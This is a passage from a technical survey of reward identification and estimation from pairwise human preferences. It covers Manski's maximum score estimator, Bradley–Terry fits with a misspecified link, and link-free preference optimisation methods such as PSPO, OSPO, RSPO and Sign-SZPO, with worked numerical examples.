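Under a rival set of weights, 3 and −2.5, raters would split evenly when a response that is one point more accurate is 120 words longer, instead of 150. If it is 135 words longer, it scores higher than the other response under the true weights but lower under the rival weights. If raters compare such pairs often enough, the majority will prefer the longer response, which rules out the rival weights. On the graph, the pairs ranked differently under two sets of weights form a wedge between their boundaries. The wedge narrows as the rival weights approach the true ones, so ruling out every rival requires pairs arbitrarily close to the even split.

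Manski's theorem in *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (1985) guarantees such pairs by requiring one feature with a non-zero weight to vary continuously over the whole number line, whatever the values of the other features. It also requires that no feature is always a combination of the others. The paper also shows that the choices do not identify the weights, even up to scale, if the features are bounded and the reward difference always stays at least some fixed distance from zero. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a much worse one could have this problem, because a slight change in the weights would not change any predicted majority.

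Some preference datasets don't need a feature with an unlimited range. If a developer draws both responses independently from the same continuous distribution of features, small differences between them occur in every direction around zero. Every wedge starts at the origin, so it contains some of these pairs. An unlimited range matters more when the other features take only a few values, because the continuous feature may then have to offset a large difference in them.

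### The maximum score estimator

Manski's estimator chooses the weights that correctly predict the largest number of choices. It maximizes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ½)·sgn(w·zᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if the rater chose the first response in pair i and 0 otherwise, and sgn is 1 when the reward difference is zero or more and −1 when it is negative. Each correct prediction adds one half and each error subtracts one half. The estimator ignores how far w·z is from zero, so it needs no link.

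This robustness makes the estimator converge slowly. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2025) reports that, when the data identify the weights, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of choices. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many choices, compared with four times for ordinary logistic regression. The count of correct predictions is also a step function, so an optimiser cannot follow its slope, and finding the best weights is NP-hard. Horowitz and Lee note that exact methods have typically handled around a thousand observations and a limited number of parameters. In 1992 Horowitz replaced the steps with smooth curves, which speeds up convergence under extra smoothness conditions. Some recent methods for training language models without assuming a link function build on estimators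 like these.

### When the reward function is unrestricted

An analyst who does not want to assume that the reward is a weighted sum can instead suppose that A wins when h(A, B) exceeds the noise difference, where h is an unknown function of both responses' features and the noise is independent of them. Applying the same increasing function to both sides leaves every choice unchanged. French and Taber (2010), in *Identification of Models of the Labor Market*, use this fact to convert the noise to a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The converted h is then the choice probability, which the analyst could already observe without the model.

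Requiring h(A, B) to equal r(A) − r(B) excludes most of these transformations. This restores the common-link model, in which sufficiently varied rewards are unique up to a positive affine transformation. The results then depend on both the noise and the reward function:

| Reward function | Noise independent of the features | Median-zero noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | Weights up to scale, and the link | Weights up to scale |
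| Unrestricted function of features | Reward up to a positive affine transformation, and the link | Ordering only |

All four entries assume sufficiently varied data.

Some useful assumptions about the function are weaker than requiring it to be a weighted sum. Matzkin (1992), in *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation of the Binary Threshold Crossing and the Binary Choice Models*, proved that choices can identify both the function and the noise distribution without assuming a formula for either, and gave a consistent joint maximum likelihood estimator. The noise must be independent of the features, and the function must satisfy shape restrictions. Tang lists monotonicity, concavity and homogeneity as examples.

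Homogeneity of degree one, for instance, means that doubling every feature doubles the reward. The square root of the product of accuracy and depth has this property, although it is not a weighted sum. If a reward and an increasing transformation of it both have this property, the transformation can only multiply the reward by a constant. Matzkin (2021), in *Nonparametric Identification*, gives the general principle for a class of models in which choices reveal the function's ordering. In these models, the function is identified within any set where no two members are increasing transformations of each other. But the restriction has to come from knowledge of the subject. Economic theory sometimes implies homogeneity, but there is no obvious reason why doubling a written answer's score on every feature should double its reward.

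Another approach uses what econometricians, following a 2000 paper by Lewbel, call a special regressor. This is a feature that enters the reward with a known weight, varies widely and is independent of the noise once the other features are held fixed. For example, a developer could attach a random waiting time to each response and measure rewards in seconds of waiting. The share of raters who choose A despite ten extra seconds is the share for whom A's perceived lead is worth more than ten seconds. Varying the wait can reveal the whole distribution of the perceived lead, not only its median, if some waits are long enough that nobody chooses A and others are short enough that everybody does. Measuring rewards in seconds also assumes that every second of waiting lowers the reward by the same amount.

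### Features with few values

Many features of a response are discrete. For example, a rater may mark an answer as safe or unsafe, or grade its clarity from 1 to 5. With such features, there may be no pair in the wedge between two sets of weights, so both sets will fit.

For example, suppose the reward is accuracy plus 0.62 times clarity, where the weight on accuracy is fixed at 1 and both features are graded on the same number of levels. If one response is p points more accurate and the other is q points clearer, the majority preference shows whether the weight on clarity is above or below p/q. With exact choice probabilities for every possible pair, the analyst can narrow the weight down to the following ranges.

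| Levels of each feature | Median-zero noise | Noise independent of the features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 0.667 | 0.6 to 0.625 |
| 11 | 0.6 to 0.625 | 0.615 to 0.625 |

Independence narrows the range because the analyst can also rank the reward gaps. Suppose each feature has two levels, and a response that is better only on clarity beats its rival more often than an accurate but unclear response beats a clear but inaccurate one. Under a common link, the first reward gap, w, must exceed the second, (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w, so the weight w on clarity is above one third.

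These ranges also depend on the link being increasing. *Partial Identification in Monotone Binary Models* (Magnac and Maurin, 2008) cites a result by Bierens and Hartog that, when all features are discrete and the link can be any function, almost any weights fit the average outcomes. This is because almost any weights give each combination of features a different value of w·z, and an unrestricted link can assign each value its observed probability. Magnac and Maurin study a special regressor that takes only a few values. Under their conditions, the remaining weights lie in a bounded convex set, and ordinary linear regressions give the limits for each weight.

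Even a wide range can be enough to predict some choices. With three levels, the weight on clarity lies between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a new response loses one point of accuracy but gains three of clarity. Its reward difference lies between 0.5 and 2, so a majority must prefer it. If it loses two points of accuracy and gains three of clarity, the difference lies between −0.5 and 1, and the model makes no prediction. Horowitz and Lee compute these limits with two linear programs, one for the smallest possible difference and one for the largest. They prove that abstaining when the limits have opposite signs minimizes the worst-case loss, provided that the loss from abstaining is smaller than that from a wrong prediction and larger than that from a correct one.

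### Even splits and unstable estimates

Discrete features also make estimation harder. Suppose the true weight on clarity is exactly 0.5 and both features have three levels. Raters then split evenly between two responses if one is a point more accurate and the other is two points clearer. An analyst who knew this probability exactly would conclude that the weight is 0.5. But in a finite sample, one side nearly always has a small majority by chance. The maximum score estimator fits this majority, so it returns either the range from 0 to 0.5 or the range from 0.5 to 1, depending on which side has it.

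More data do not help, because each side still wins about half the time. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2022; last revised June 2026) proves general versions of this result. Maximum score and related estimators can converge to a random set, drawn from a fixed list of regions, instead of the identified set. Even knowing the exact choice probabilities would not fix the estimator, because its formula gives zero weight to an evenly split pair. In the example, it would then return the whole range from 0 to 1.

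Their remedy is to keep only the weights that fall within the estimator's range, end points included, with probability above some threshold between one half and one. Each of the two ranges appears about half the time, but 0.5 is an end point of both, so it is the only value kept. In practice, the analyst approximates these probabilities by rerunning the estimator on many random resamples much smaller than the dataset. Khan and colleagues applied the method to the 2019 UK general election and obtained a strict subset of the maximum score region. They also reached a conclusion, missed by the standard estimate, about how the Brexit vote affected Labour-held seats.

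Horowitz and Lee assume that no pair splits exactly evenly. They argue that even splits add little in practice, because an estimated probability is rarely exactly one half and the analyst would have to decide how close counts as equal. Exact ties may well be rare in preference data, but near-ties cause similar instability. If the weight on clarity were 0.51 and the noise logistic, the clearer response in the example would win 50.5 per cent of the time. After 1,000 comparisons, there would still be about a 38 per cent chance that the majority favoured the less clear response. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 27,000 comparisons.

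### Text embeddings as features

For language models, the obvious features are embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Pukdee and colleagues, for example, built linear reward layers on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which represents each position in a text by 4,096 numbers.

For embeddings, it is easier to defend the assumption that the noise has median zero than the assumption that it is independent of the feature differences. An answer and a light edit of it are easy to compare and have similar embeddings, so the spread of the noise probably depends on the feature differences. The median could still be zero, unless the raters' disagreements are skewed.

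The support conditions can hold only approximately because embeddings, though they look continuous, take finitely many values for texts below any given length, and a dataset contains far fewer. Rosen and Ura (2020), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, point out that the finite set of feature values in a real dataset cannot satisfy a condition like Manski's. They define the set of weights that the analyst could not rule out even with exact choice probabilities at those values. A valid test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate rejects any member of this set at most 5 per cent of the time. Drawing both responses from the same language model should produce more near-ties, and so a smaller set, than pairing strong answers with weak ones.

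The number of coordinates is a more serious obstacle. If a dataset has 4,000 compared pairs and their differences in 4,096 coordinates are linearly independent, every possible pattern of winners has some weights that fit it. For almost any new pair, some of the weights that fit the data favor the first response and others favor the second. Horowitz and Lee's rule would then give no prediction unless the analyst also restricted the weights in some other way. Having more pairs than coordinates helps, but each majority still gives only one inequality. If the dataset has only one choice per pair, the analyst also doesn't observe the majorities.

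Even with enough data, the ratios between reward gaps would depend on the choice of embedding. A reward that is linear in one embedding is usually not linear in a nonlinear transformation of it, and assuming that the noise has median zero doesn't help us tell which embedding has the right spacing. The problem is worse for developers who train the whole network. A reward model's last layer is linear in the features computed just before it, but training adjusts those features too. A flexible network with a linear last layer that can represent rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for three responses can also represent 4, 8 and 10. We therefore learn almost nothing about the gaps from knowing that the reward is linear in learned features.

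## What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when the link is wrong

Most developers fit the Bradley–Terry model, although raters' choices may not follow its logistic link. With unlimited data, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, giving more weight to the pairs that raters compare more often. If raters compare every pair equally often and all pairs share a link, the fitted scores still rank the responses correctly. If raters compare only some of the pairs, the ranking can be wrong no matter how much data the developer collects.

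### The closest Bradley–Terry probabilities

Suppose raters choose A over B with probability p and the model predicts q. The average training penalty for this pair is lowest when q = p. It is not zero even then, because the raters' choices vary. The extra penalty for predicting q instead of p is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The same error in a predicted probability increases the expected log loss more when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. Predicting 0.60 when the truth is 0.50 adds about 0.02, while predicting 0.88 when the truth is 0.98 adds about 0.07.

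Pukdee and colleagues prove that the penalty for a whole dataset splits in the same way. If no record compares a response with itself,

average penalty = C + Σ w·KL(true probability, fitted probability).

The sum runs over all compared pairs, and w is each pair's share of the comparisons. The constant C measures the variation in the raters' choices, which no reward can remove. Training therefore minimizes the average divergence, weighted by how often raters compared each pair. If some reward fits the choices exactly, the divergence falls to zero. Otherwise, the fit trades off errors among the pairs.

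This is a case of a general theorem that Halbert White published in 1982. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) restates it for models with the wrong link: as the data grow, the estimates converge, but to the wrong values. The usual formula for standard errors is also invalid, so analysts need a more robust one.

The choice of which pairs to compare can change the fitted rewards even with only three responses. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the noise difference is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A beats B and B beats C 84.1 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.67. A beats C 97.7 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 3.76. If raters compare A with B and B with C, the two fitted gaps are equal, as the true gaps are. If raters instead compare A with C and B with C, the fitted gap between A and B is 3.76 − 1.67 = 2.09, a quarter larger than the gap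 between B and C. Under the correct link, both sets of comparisons would give the same gaps.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines a target that does not depend on which raters compared which items. The target is the set of scores whose differences best match the log-odds for every pair in squared error, with all pairs weighted equally. These scores exist whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, but computing them requires a choice probability for every pair, including pairs that raters never compared.

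### The fit matches each response's wins

Let sᵢ be the fitted score of response i, Pᵢⱼ the true probability that i beats j, and wᵢⱼ the share of comparisons between them. At the minimum, the derivative of the penalty with respect to each score is zero, which gives

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·Pᵢⱼ.

The right side is the response's actual share of wins, and the left side is the share the model predicts. Two datasets with the same comparison frequencies and the same total wins for every response therefore give the same scores, even if the wins come against different opponents. For example, suppose A beats B a few more times, B beats C that many more times, and C beats A that many more times, while the number of comparisons between each pair stays the same. Every response gains as many wins as it loses, so the scores do not change.

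Pukdee and colleagues used this fact to test their result in a simulation. They created 16 lists of 128 random numbers, each serving as both a prompt and a response. A small neural network turned each list into a shorter one, and the reward was the cosine similarity of the prompt's and response's shorter lists, which lies between −1 and 1. The researchers generated one set of choices that fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and made a second by shifting wins around cycles of three responses, which broke the model without changing the best-fitting reward. They trained a network of the same design on each set and averaged the results over five runs.

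| Number of choices | Reward error, no cycles | Reward error, cycles | Probability error, no cycles | Probability error, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward error is the root-mean-square distance from the best-fitting reward, and the probability error is the mean absolute error in the choice probabilities. With more data, the learned reward approached the same target whether or not the data had cycles. But the probabilities remained much less accurate for the data with cycles, because no Bradley–Terry model can represent cycles.

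### Equal comparisons preserve the order

Suppose raters compare every pair of n responses equally often. The weights then cancel from the equation for each response's wins. Adding one half to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, gives

G(sᵢ) = ½ + Σ Pᵢⱼ, where G(t) = Σₖ σ(t − sₖ).

The left sum includes all n responses, and the right sum includes all except i. G is the same increasing function for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher fitted score. This step requires no assumption about the true link.

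Suppose all pairs share an increasing link F. If response i has a higher reward than response k, then F(rᵢ − rⱼ) is larger than F(rₖ − rⱼ) for every response j, so i has a better chance than k against any given opponent. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out this property for this class of models. It follows that i also has the higher average win rate, again counting a half for each response against itself. The fitted scores therefore have the same order as the true rewards even if the true link is far from logistic, but the gaps between the scores can be wrong.

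Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fit ranks responses by average win rate, which they call the Borda count after a voting rule. They also showed that the fit preserves the order of the average rewards when every response has independent noise from the same distribution, under a mild condition on that noise.

Raters do not have to compare all pairs equally often. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, proved that if each response i has a frequency qᵢ and the share of comparisons between i and j is proportional to qᵢ·qⱼ, the fit ranks responses by their win rates against opponents drawn with those frequencies. A developer can meet this condition for each prompt by drawing both responses independently from the same language model. Asking raters to rank a fixed set of responses also works, because each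 ranking contains every pair once. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, quote a 2022 procedure in which raters ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

In the proof, each response's score can be set independently, which is not true of a reward model. Xiao and colleagues cite a result showing that when the reward is linear in its parameters, the fit can contradict a consistent majority ordering even with equal numbers of comparisons.

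The proof also fails if the noise differs between responses. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 per cent of raters value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response B is valued at 3 by 90 per cent of raters, including everyone who likes A, and at 1 by the others. Everyone values response C at 2. The average rewards are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. But A beats each rival only 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C 90 per cent of the time. B therefore has the highest average win rate, 0.65 against 0.60 for A, so the fit ranks B first.

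### Four responses in the wrong order

When raters compare some pairs more often than others, a Bradley–Terry fit can reverse the order of the rewards even if all pairs share the same link. Let A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1.9, 1 and 0, and let the noise difference again be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Raters compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. These comparisons form a chain, A–C–D–B, with no loops, so the Bradley–Terry model can match all three probabilities exactly.

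| Comparison | True reward gap | Probability | Fitted gap | Fitted gap per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1 | 0.841 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C over D | 1 | 0.841 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| B over D | 1.9 | 0.971 | 3.52 | 1.85 |

Adding the first two fitted gaps puts A about 3.34 above D. B is about 3.52 above D, so the fit ranks B over A. It predicts that B would beat A 54.6 per cent of the time, but A would actually beat B 54.0 per cent of the time.

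The log-odds per unit of reward rise with the size of the gap, from 1.60 at a gap of 0.1 to 1.67 at 1 and 1.88 at 2. If this rate were constant, the wrong link would change only the unit of the scale. Because it rises, one long step adds more to the fitted score than two short steps that cover the same distance. A is two short steps from D and B is one long step from D, so the fit favors B and would rank it above A if B's true reward were anything above about 1.82. Fitting a normal link to logistic choices creates the opposite bias, in favor of the response at the end of the short steps.

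More comparisons of the same three pairs make the fit more likely to rank the wrong item, B, first. This happens about 79 per cent of the time with 1,000 comparisons of each pair, and more than 99 per cent with 10,000.

Comparing other pairs fixes the order:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry fit to the three pairs | 3.34 | 3.52 | 1.67 | 0 |
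| Bradley–Terry fit to all six pairs, equally often | 3.48 | 3.31 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Least squares on the log-odds of all six pairs | 3.63 | 3.45 | 1.87 | 0 |

The developer can get the order right without comparing all six pairs. With exact probabilities, adding one comparison of A with B for every ten comparisons of each original pair is enough. However, none of the three fits gets the ratios of all the gaps right.

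Tang and colleagues give a more extreme example with five players. Player 2 has a 60 per cent chance of beating player 3 and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else, but the fit gives player 2 a score of 0.89 and player 3 a score of 4.60. Player 3 has played only the weakest player and won 99 per cent of those games. Player 2's score depends on a chain through player 4, who beats the weakest player only 51 per cent of the time. No common link fits this example, because player 1 beats each of the others 99 per cent of the time, and under a common link those others would all have to be equally strong. In their simulation with 10,000 games, even players whose scores were clearly separated could be in the wrong order.

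### Experiments on margin and connectivity

A fit to a finite dataset also has sampling error. Pukdee and colleagues show that a moderate error is less likely to reverse the ranking of two responses when the true gap between their rewards, or margin, is large. Their bound on the error in the estimated gaps also shrinks as the connectivity degree rises. In the four-response example, the connectivity degree is 0.78 for the chain and 2.67 when raters compare all six pairs equally often.

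Separate experiments examined the two factors using the same 16 items. The simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so these experiments concern how quickly a network learns, not what happens when the link is wrong.

To test the effect of the margin, they replaced each prompt's rewards with equally spaced values in the same order, so every gap was at least 0.125. Networks trained on these rewards ordered more pairs correctly. The advantage was largest among pairs whose original gaps were in the smallest 10 or 30 per cent, and it shrank as the data grew.

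To vary the connectivity, they drew rejected responses with probability proportional to exp(α·r), where r is the true reward, so poor responses were more likely to be drawn when α was negative and good ones when it was positive. They then adjusted the distribution of preferred responses so that the choices still fitted the same reward.

| α | −16 | −4 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
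| Connectivity degree | 0.033 | 0.96 | 3.97 | 3.28 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

Datasets with low connectivity reliably led to poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. The bound covers the worst case, so low connectivity makes some rewards hard to learn, but the true reward may not be one of them.

In a third experiment, they multiplied all the rewards by a constant and chose the distribution of rejected responses that maximized connectivity. This always gave higher connectivity than drawing rejected responses uniformly, but it improved accuracy only when the constant was large. When the constant was small, the gaps between rewards were too small for the network to learn the order, regardless of connectivity.

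A developer can use connectivity to find poorly covered parts of a dataset before training. But connectivity measures only the coverage of the comparisons, so it cannot show that the link is wrong.

### Which checks would catch the error

Developers often test a reward model on choices held out from training. If these choices come from the same three pairs as in the four-response example, the test cannot reveal the reversal. The model predicts all three probabilities exactly, so it is well calibrated and its accuracy is 88.5 per cent, the highest possible.

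Testing on all six pairs equally often helps only a little in revealing the misfit if the developer measures accuracy. The model scores 81.8 per cent, against a best possible 83.1 per cent, because A and B are so close that choosing the wrong one barely lowers accuracy. Comparing A with B directly and checking the predicted probability is more informative. The model predicts that A will win 45.4 per cent of the time, but A wins 54.0 per cent. If the fitted scores are already precise, detecting this misfit takes about 270 comparisons, by the same standard used in the earlier test of logistic against normal links. Showing that A wins more than half the time takes about 1,200.

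The comparison between A and B closes a loop, so a developer can also apply the triangle test and the ratio condition for Bradley–Terry, extended to four responses. The developer can also refit the model with more weight on some pairs. If the model is right, the scores should change only by sampling error. On the original chain, reweighting changes nothing because the model fits every pair exactly.

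Refitting with a different link can help even on a chain. A normal link would put A ahead of B, which would show the developer that the order of the two depends on the link, though not which link is right. Agreement between the two fits would be weaker evidence, since both could be wrong. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of transitive choices that such standard models fit poorly.

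Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model by adding features to it. They fitted scores to half of the data, then checked whether adding each competitor's score as a separate feature improved the fit on the other half. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, these features should not help. They found no misfit with this test on data from the chatbot leaderboard Chatbot Arena, but a second version, with features designed to detect cycles, rejected the model with a p-value of 0.001. Such a test can therefore miss a misfit that its features do not capture.

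The problem was hard to detect from predictive performance on the same data. Elo, which updates Bradley–Terry scores after each comparison, had an average log loss of 0.6607. Predicting from each pair's past win rate, which doesn't require a single score for each model, gave a slightly worse loss of 0.6619. The scores of paired models had a correlation of 0.37, so stronger models tended to face stronger opponents. This pairing pattern doesn't meet the condition that guarantees the right order. The most useful extra comparisons are between responses that have similar scores and are connected only by long chains of comparisons, because small errors in the link can add up along a chain and reverse their order.

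## Learning without choosing a link

A Bradley–Terry fit with the wrong link can rank responses in the wrong order, but some training methods don't require the developer to choose a link. They differ in how much they are designed to learn from the preference data. Kallus's semiparametric preference optimization recovers reward differences up to a common scale. Zhang and Ying's Sign-SZPO estimates only which of two versions of a model has the higher average reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, train classifiers whose scores need only put responses in the right order.

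### How a trained model defines a reward

Kallus looks for the language model with the highest average reward among those that stay within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original model. Let π₀(y | x) be the original model's probability of writing response y to prompt x. The best model then has probabilities

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the size of the divergence budget determines β. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

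r(x, y) = β·h(x, y) + β·log Z(x), where h(x, y) = log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two responses to the same prompt. If t is the first response's value of h minus the second's, the reward difference is βt, and the first response wins with probability F(βt). This probability is an increasing function of t, which we can call G. Since F is unknown, G is just another unknown link, and the developer never has to separate β from F.

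For example, let A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and suppose the original model writes each a third of the time. With a divergence budget of about 0.19, β is 2 and the best model writes A 14 per cent of the time, B 23 per cent and C 63 per cent. The gaps in h are 0.5 and 1, half the gaps in reward. If the rewards were 2, 4 and 8 and the noise were twice as large, the choice probabilities would be the same. β would double to 4, and the best model wouldn't change. The unit of reward doesn't matter here because the developer sets a budget for the divergence instead of a penalty on it in units of reward.

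Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, relies on the same relationship but assumes that G is logistic. It trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Kallus leaves G unknown and offers three ways to train the model, adapted from econometric estimators by Cosslett, by Klein and Spady, and by Han.

All three methods recover h only up to a positive multiple, so the developer has to rescale it after training until the model's divergence matches the budget. This step needs prompts but no further choices. With m held-out prompts, it adds an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. The theorems also assume that training can reach the best model. If it can't, the three methods may produce different approximations, and the one that predicts choices best may not achieve the highest reward.

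### Fitting an increasing link alongside the model

The first method, PSPO, finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate model. The algorithm computes t for every compared pair, sorts the pairs by t, and finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the raters' choices most probable. Suppose there are five pairs and, from lowest t to highest, the first response in each pair loses, wins, loses, wins and wins. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so the algorithm averages them, giving fitted win probabilities of 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1. It then holds this curve fixed while it adjusts the language model, and refits the curve from time to time.

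Kallus proves that the model with the highest likelihood under this scheme converges to the best one as the data grow, but does not establish how fast. Finding that model is also difficult. The likelihood can be a rough function of the model's parameters, and the fitted curve is a step function, so its flat sections have no slope for an optimiser to follow. For language models, Kallus smooths the step function and mixes in 5 per cent of a logistic curve.

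### Plugging in an estimate of the link

The second method, OSPO, uses a smooth curve from the start. It estimates the probability for one pair by averaging the outcomes of other pairs with similar values of t, weighting the closest ones most. It then treats this estimate as the link and adjusts the model to make the observed choices more probable.

A small error in the estimated link has only a second-order effect on the trained model. If the link is smooth enough and the class of models is simple, the model's error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n with n choices, so halving it takes about four times as many choices. This result needs a stronger identification condition than PSPO does. The condition is that if some curve can nearly convert a candidate's values of t into the true ones, a straight line can do so nearly as well.

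OSPO doesn't force the curve to increase, so reversing the sign of every t gives a decreasing curve that fits the choices equally well. The resulting model, however, would favor the worst responses. The developer therefore checks after training whether t is positively correlated with the raters' choices, and reverses its sign if not.

### Ranking pairs of pairs

The third method, RSPO, doesn't estimate a link. For each compared pair, let s be the value of h for the response the rater chose minus its value for the other response. If the candidate model disagrees with the rater, s is negative. The version Kallus recommends assumes a symmetric link. It takes two compared pairs at a time, counts them as correctly ranked if their values of s add up to more than zero, and looks for the model with the highest count.

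Suppose a model agrees with one rater by a margin of 3 and disagrees with another by a margin of 1. The signed margins sum to 2, so RSPO counts the two pairs as correctly ranked. If the model agrees by 1 and disagrees by 3, the sum is -2 and RSPO does not count them as correctly ranked. Manski's maximum score estimator would score both cases the same, since each has one correct prediction and one error. RSPO favors models that confine their errors to close pairs, so it uses information about the size of the gaps.

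RSPO's guaranteed error shrinks at about the same rate as OSPO's for simple classes of models, but it can shrink much more slowly for richer ones. In one case Kallus works out, the guaranteed error after n choices shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving it then takes 16 times as many choices for OSPO and about 4,000 times as many for RSPO.

The count of correct rankings also has no useful gradient, so in practice Kallus replaces it with the penalty log(1 + exp(−(s₁ + s₂))). DPO's penalty is the same function of a single s. RSPO's guarantees don't cover this version, which partly brings back the assumption that Kallus set out to remove. With unlimited data and no restrictions on t, the penalty would push t towards the log-odds of each choice, which are proportional to the reward difference only if the link is logistic.

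### Tests with a distorted logistic link

Kallus tested the methods on simulated raters whose link was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted to the left and the other to the right:

½σ(4(u − k)) + ½σ(4(u + k)).

Here u is the reward difference and k is the size of the shift. With k = 0 the link is logistic.

| Reward difference | Probability with k = 0 | Probability with k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
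| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.75 |
| 2 | more than 0.999 | 0.94 |

With k = 1.5, raters are close to guessing when the difference is 1 or less, but they are nearly always right when it is 2. The log-odds at 2 are more than 11 times those at 1, so this is a severe test of a method that assumes a logistic link.

In the first experiment, each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers and the model chose among 10 actions. The original model chose each action equally often. A randomly generated neural network determined the true rewards. Kallus trained each method on 1,000 compared pairs, repeated this 1,000 times, and measured the average reward at a divergence budget of 0.2.

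All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As k rose to 1.5, DPO's reward fell. RSPO's reward also fell, but it fell less at small distortions. PSPO did less well overall but was almost unaffected by the distortion. OSPO did best throughout, so in this experiment the developer lost little by not knowing that the link was logistic.

The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, after light training on UltraFeedback. For each of 5,000 prompts, the model generated two responses of up to 128 tokens. A larger reward model scored them, and Kallus rescaled the score differences to have a standard deviation of 1 before simulating the choices. The test used a divergence budget of 0.5 and four repetitions. DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from logistic, while the other methods were more robust. But the ranking of the new methods changed, with RSPO the most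 stable and OSPO and PSPO noisier.

Kallus advises reading this experiment only qualitatively. Each run trained on 100 batches of four choices, so it used at most 400 of the 5,000. The evaluation used 64 prompts from the same 5,000. The distortion was also milder for a given k, because this experiment dropped the factor of 4 from the link. With k = 1.5, the log-odds at a difference of 2 would be 2.2 times those at 1, compared with exactly 2 times for a logistic link. Within each experiment, all pairs had the same link, so neither experiment tested noise that differs from pair to pair.

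### Sign-SZPO: comparing slightly different models

Zhang and Ying designed Sign-SZPO for agents that act over many steps, such as simulated robots. At each stage, the algorithm copies the agent and adds a small random change to the copy's parameters. Both versions attempt the task, and raters say which did better. If most prefer the altered version, the algorithm moves the agent's parameters in the direction of the change; otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction.

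For a small change, average reward changes by approximately its slope in that direction times the size of the change. The sign of the difference therefore shows which direction increases average reward. Over many random directions, the agent's average reward tends to rise, even though the algorithm never estimates how steep the slope is.

The link must be strictly increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero. Raters compare batches of D attempts, and their choice must depend on the difference between the batches' average rewards. Under these conditions, the agent approaches a point where small parameter changes no longer improve the average reward to first order. This may not be the best possible agent. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the remaining slope is

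√d·(√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0)·N^(1/4)) + √ε).

Here d is the number of parameters, H is the length of an attempt, T is the number of updates and N is the number of batch comparisons per update. F′(0) is the slope of the link at zero, so raters who can tell close alternatives apart make learning faster. The last term, ε, is how far apart two agents' average rewards must be before raters reliably favor the better one. It shrinks at least as fast as H/√D.

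To halve the bound on the remaining slope, a developer needs four times as many updates and 16 times as many comparisons per update, or 64 times as many comparisons in total. Each batch may also need 16 times as many attempts.

Larger batches matter because most raters can prefer the agent with the lower average reward. In an example from the longer version of Zhang and Ying, one agent always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability q, and otherwise has a 20% chance of earning 5 and an 80% chance of earning 0. Its average is 1 + q, so it is the better agent. But if raters see one attempt from each and always choose the higher reward, they prefer it with probability 0.2 + 0.8q, which is below one half when q is below 0.375. With a logistic link, the threshold is about 0.277. Averaging over more attempts reduces the problem, but raters then have to judge whole batches.

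The algorithm doesn't use the link, but its success still depends on the link's shape. The problem disappears if the link is linear over the whole range of reward differences, because the average choice probability depends only on the difference in average reward.

### What Sign-SZPO gained and lost in tests

Zhang and Ying trained agents with about 6,000 parameters to control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They gave each method 1,000 updates, with one pair of attempts per update and 101 simulated raters, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The raters had a logistic link in one set of tests and a linear link, capped at 0 and 1, in the other. The competing methods in the table always assumed a logistic link. ZPG is similar to Sign-SZPO, but it inverts the link to estimate the size of each difference. Online DPO applies DPO to new attempts as training proceeds.

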